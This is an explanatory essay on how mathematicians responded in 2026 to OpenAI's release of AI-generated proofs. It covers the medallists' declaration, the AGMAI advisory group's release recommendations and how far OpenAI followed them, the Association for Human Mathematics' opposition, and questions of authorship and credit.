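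The medallists, who do not name OpenAI or mention Navier-Stokes, argue that famous problems have served as landmarks by which mathematicians measure their understanding. Solving one was a sure sign of new insight. Colleagues then discussed and simplified the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies use the same problems as benchmarks, so for them the work is over once they have the answer. The medallists fear that an accelerating stream of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

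They also object that companies rush their announcements, leaving no time to write a proof up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The medallists think this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. Miller had made a similar complaint about one paper a month earlier.

Unlike the Leiden group, the medallists proposed no rules. They accept that AI could improve and speed up real mathematical study, and write that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Yu Deng, who had sounded fairly optimistic at the July congress, signed. Tsimerman and Gowers were not among the first 25 signatories.

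OpenAI soon responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which began work on 21 September at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Gowers and Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof, as well as Tillmann and the physicist Edward Witten.

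Some mathematicians suspected the group of being too close to OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer, a member who had also signed the medallists' declaration, complained of "a torrent of misinformation". He wrote that members receive no money and, apart from the usual confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. Even so, their first task came from OpenAI, which wanted advice on how to release a large number of new results and already had more than 100.

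### Rules for releasing results

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, then gives advice for companies that do it anyway.

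AGMAI's answer to Kowal's question depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the old customs apply, and that person should post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company must help people understand it and pay for much of the work, while mathematicians decide how to do it. This is more than OpenAI promised in August, which was only to answer for correctness.

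A week later OpenAI published its 372 results and described the terms of the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company said it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, but it followed some much more closely than others.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Called it important to continue |
| Find and cite earlier ideas, even if the model discovered them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
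| Write each proof up as a readable, conventional paper | Published papers that Calegari called "atrociously written" |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published ten reasoning summaries and estimates of the computing used |
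| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published figures on attempts, with fewer than one in ten of about 4,000 problems solved |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with independent nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

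The figures on failed attempts were the clearest improvement. Gary Marcus and Wood had complained in May that they were missing, and Willison had in August. The figures make the model look less impressive, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish them. AGMAI's request to document how AI came to be used on each problem would matter most in a case like Navier-Stokes, where the whole dispute is about what prompted the attempt.

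### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work"

Other mathematicians thought negotiating with OpenAI was a mistake. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), or AHM, had announced its founding on 12 September, the day after the medallists' declaration. Members publicly commit not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated texts. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Membership is free, and the association has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. It sees AI as a threat to mathematics because people develop expertise by writing and thinking carefully themselves.

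On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted on his blog. The association wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise. In the version on its own website, it also calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

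The complaint about AGMAI is only half right. The group opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop this kind of testing, but it also said that companies with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. Publishing the 372 results therefore followed its advice, though the manner of publication often did not. Continuing to test went against that advice. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries on 26 October. The company had found one of them, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves, on 18 October, nearly three weeks after AGMAI's request.

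Aaronson criticized the association on 9 October and noted that people on social media had widely mocked its line about nobody asking for the work. He imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove his bizarre identities. He added that the association's members speak for themselves and not for all mathematicians. He called it untenable to demand that nobody spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their open problems with AI. He thought the demand serves mathematicians' careers without any argument that it serves the public, and violates the principle that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a problem. He also thought it unenforceable, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same abilities.

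Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to work on an open problem. Mathematicians did not ask for the unit distance disproof either, and most of those who read it closely were delighted. But the Association for Human Mathematics has concerns besides spoiled fun. On its home page, it also mentions students who lose the chance to gain a deep understanding, and journals that face an explosion of submissions written partly with AI. Both problems could affect the public if it needs people who understand mathematics. Aaronson's point about enforcement is strong against a general ban on AI, but weaker against AGMAI's request, which concerns only models that a few companies control.

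He also agreed with the association that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. He thought this mattered much more for the pace and safety of AI development than for mathematics.

### After October

In its 26 October announcement, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and said it was trying a new approach. It had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to understand the new results and advise on how to release them. The company had also recruited outside mathematicians in May, but only for one short proof.

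If AI manuscripts are raw data, Kowal's question has a different answer, because data has a source rather than an author. The people who interpret the data write the papers. This is close to Gowers's suggestion that whoever explains a machine's proof should get most of the credit. Treating manuscripts as raw data could also give companies an excuse to publish papers that nobody can read. AGMAI had asked companies to improve the writing and citations before release so that mathematicians wouldn't have to.

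OpenAI also gave more researchers free access to its public models. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* expanded a programme, begun as a pilot in July, from 100,000 people to as many as 200,000. Each new grant covers a recipient and up to two collaborators, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. This helps with the Leiden group's worry about researchers who can't get the tools, but it doesn't address companies testing problems on models that nobody else has.

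OpenAI made these changes, but AGMAI's advice is for every AI company. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November lacked the friendly introduction and readable argument that AGMAI recommends. It is also unclear which of AGMAI's two sets of rules should apply to the proof. Alpöge guided much of the work, so he has a better claim to authorship than anyone at OpenAI had in May. But AGMAI expects an author to understand the whole proof, and Alpöge couldn't keep up with Claude near the end.
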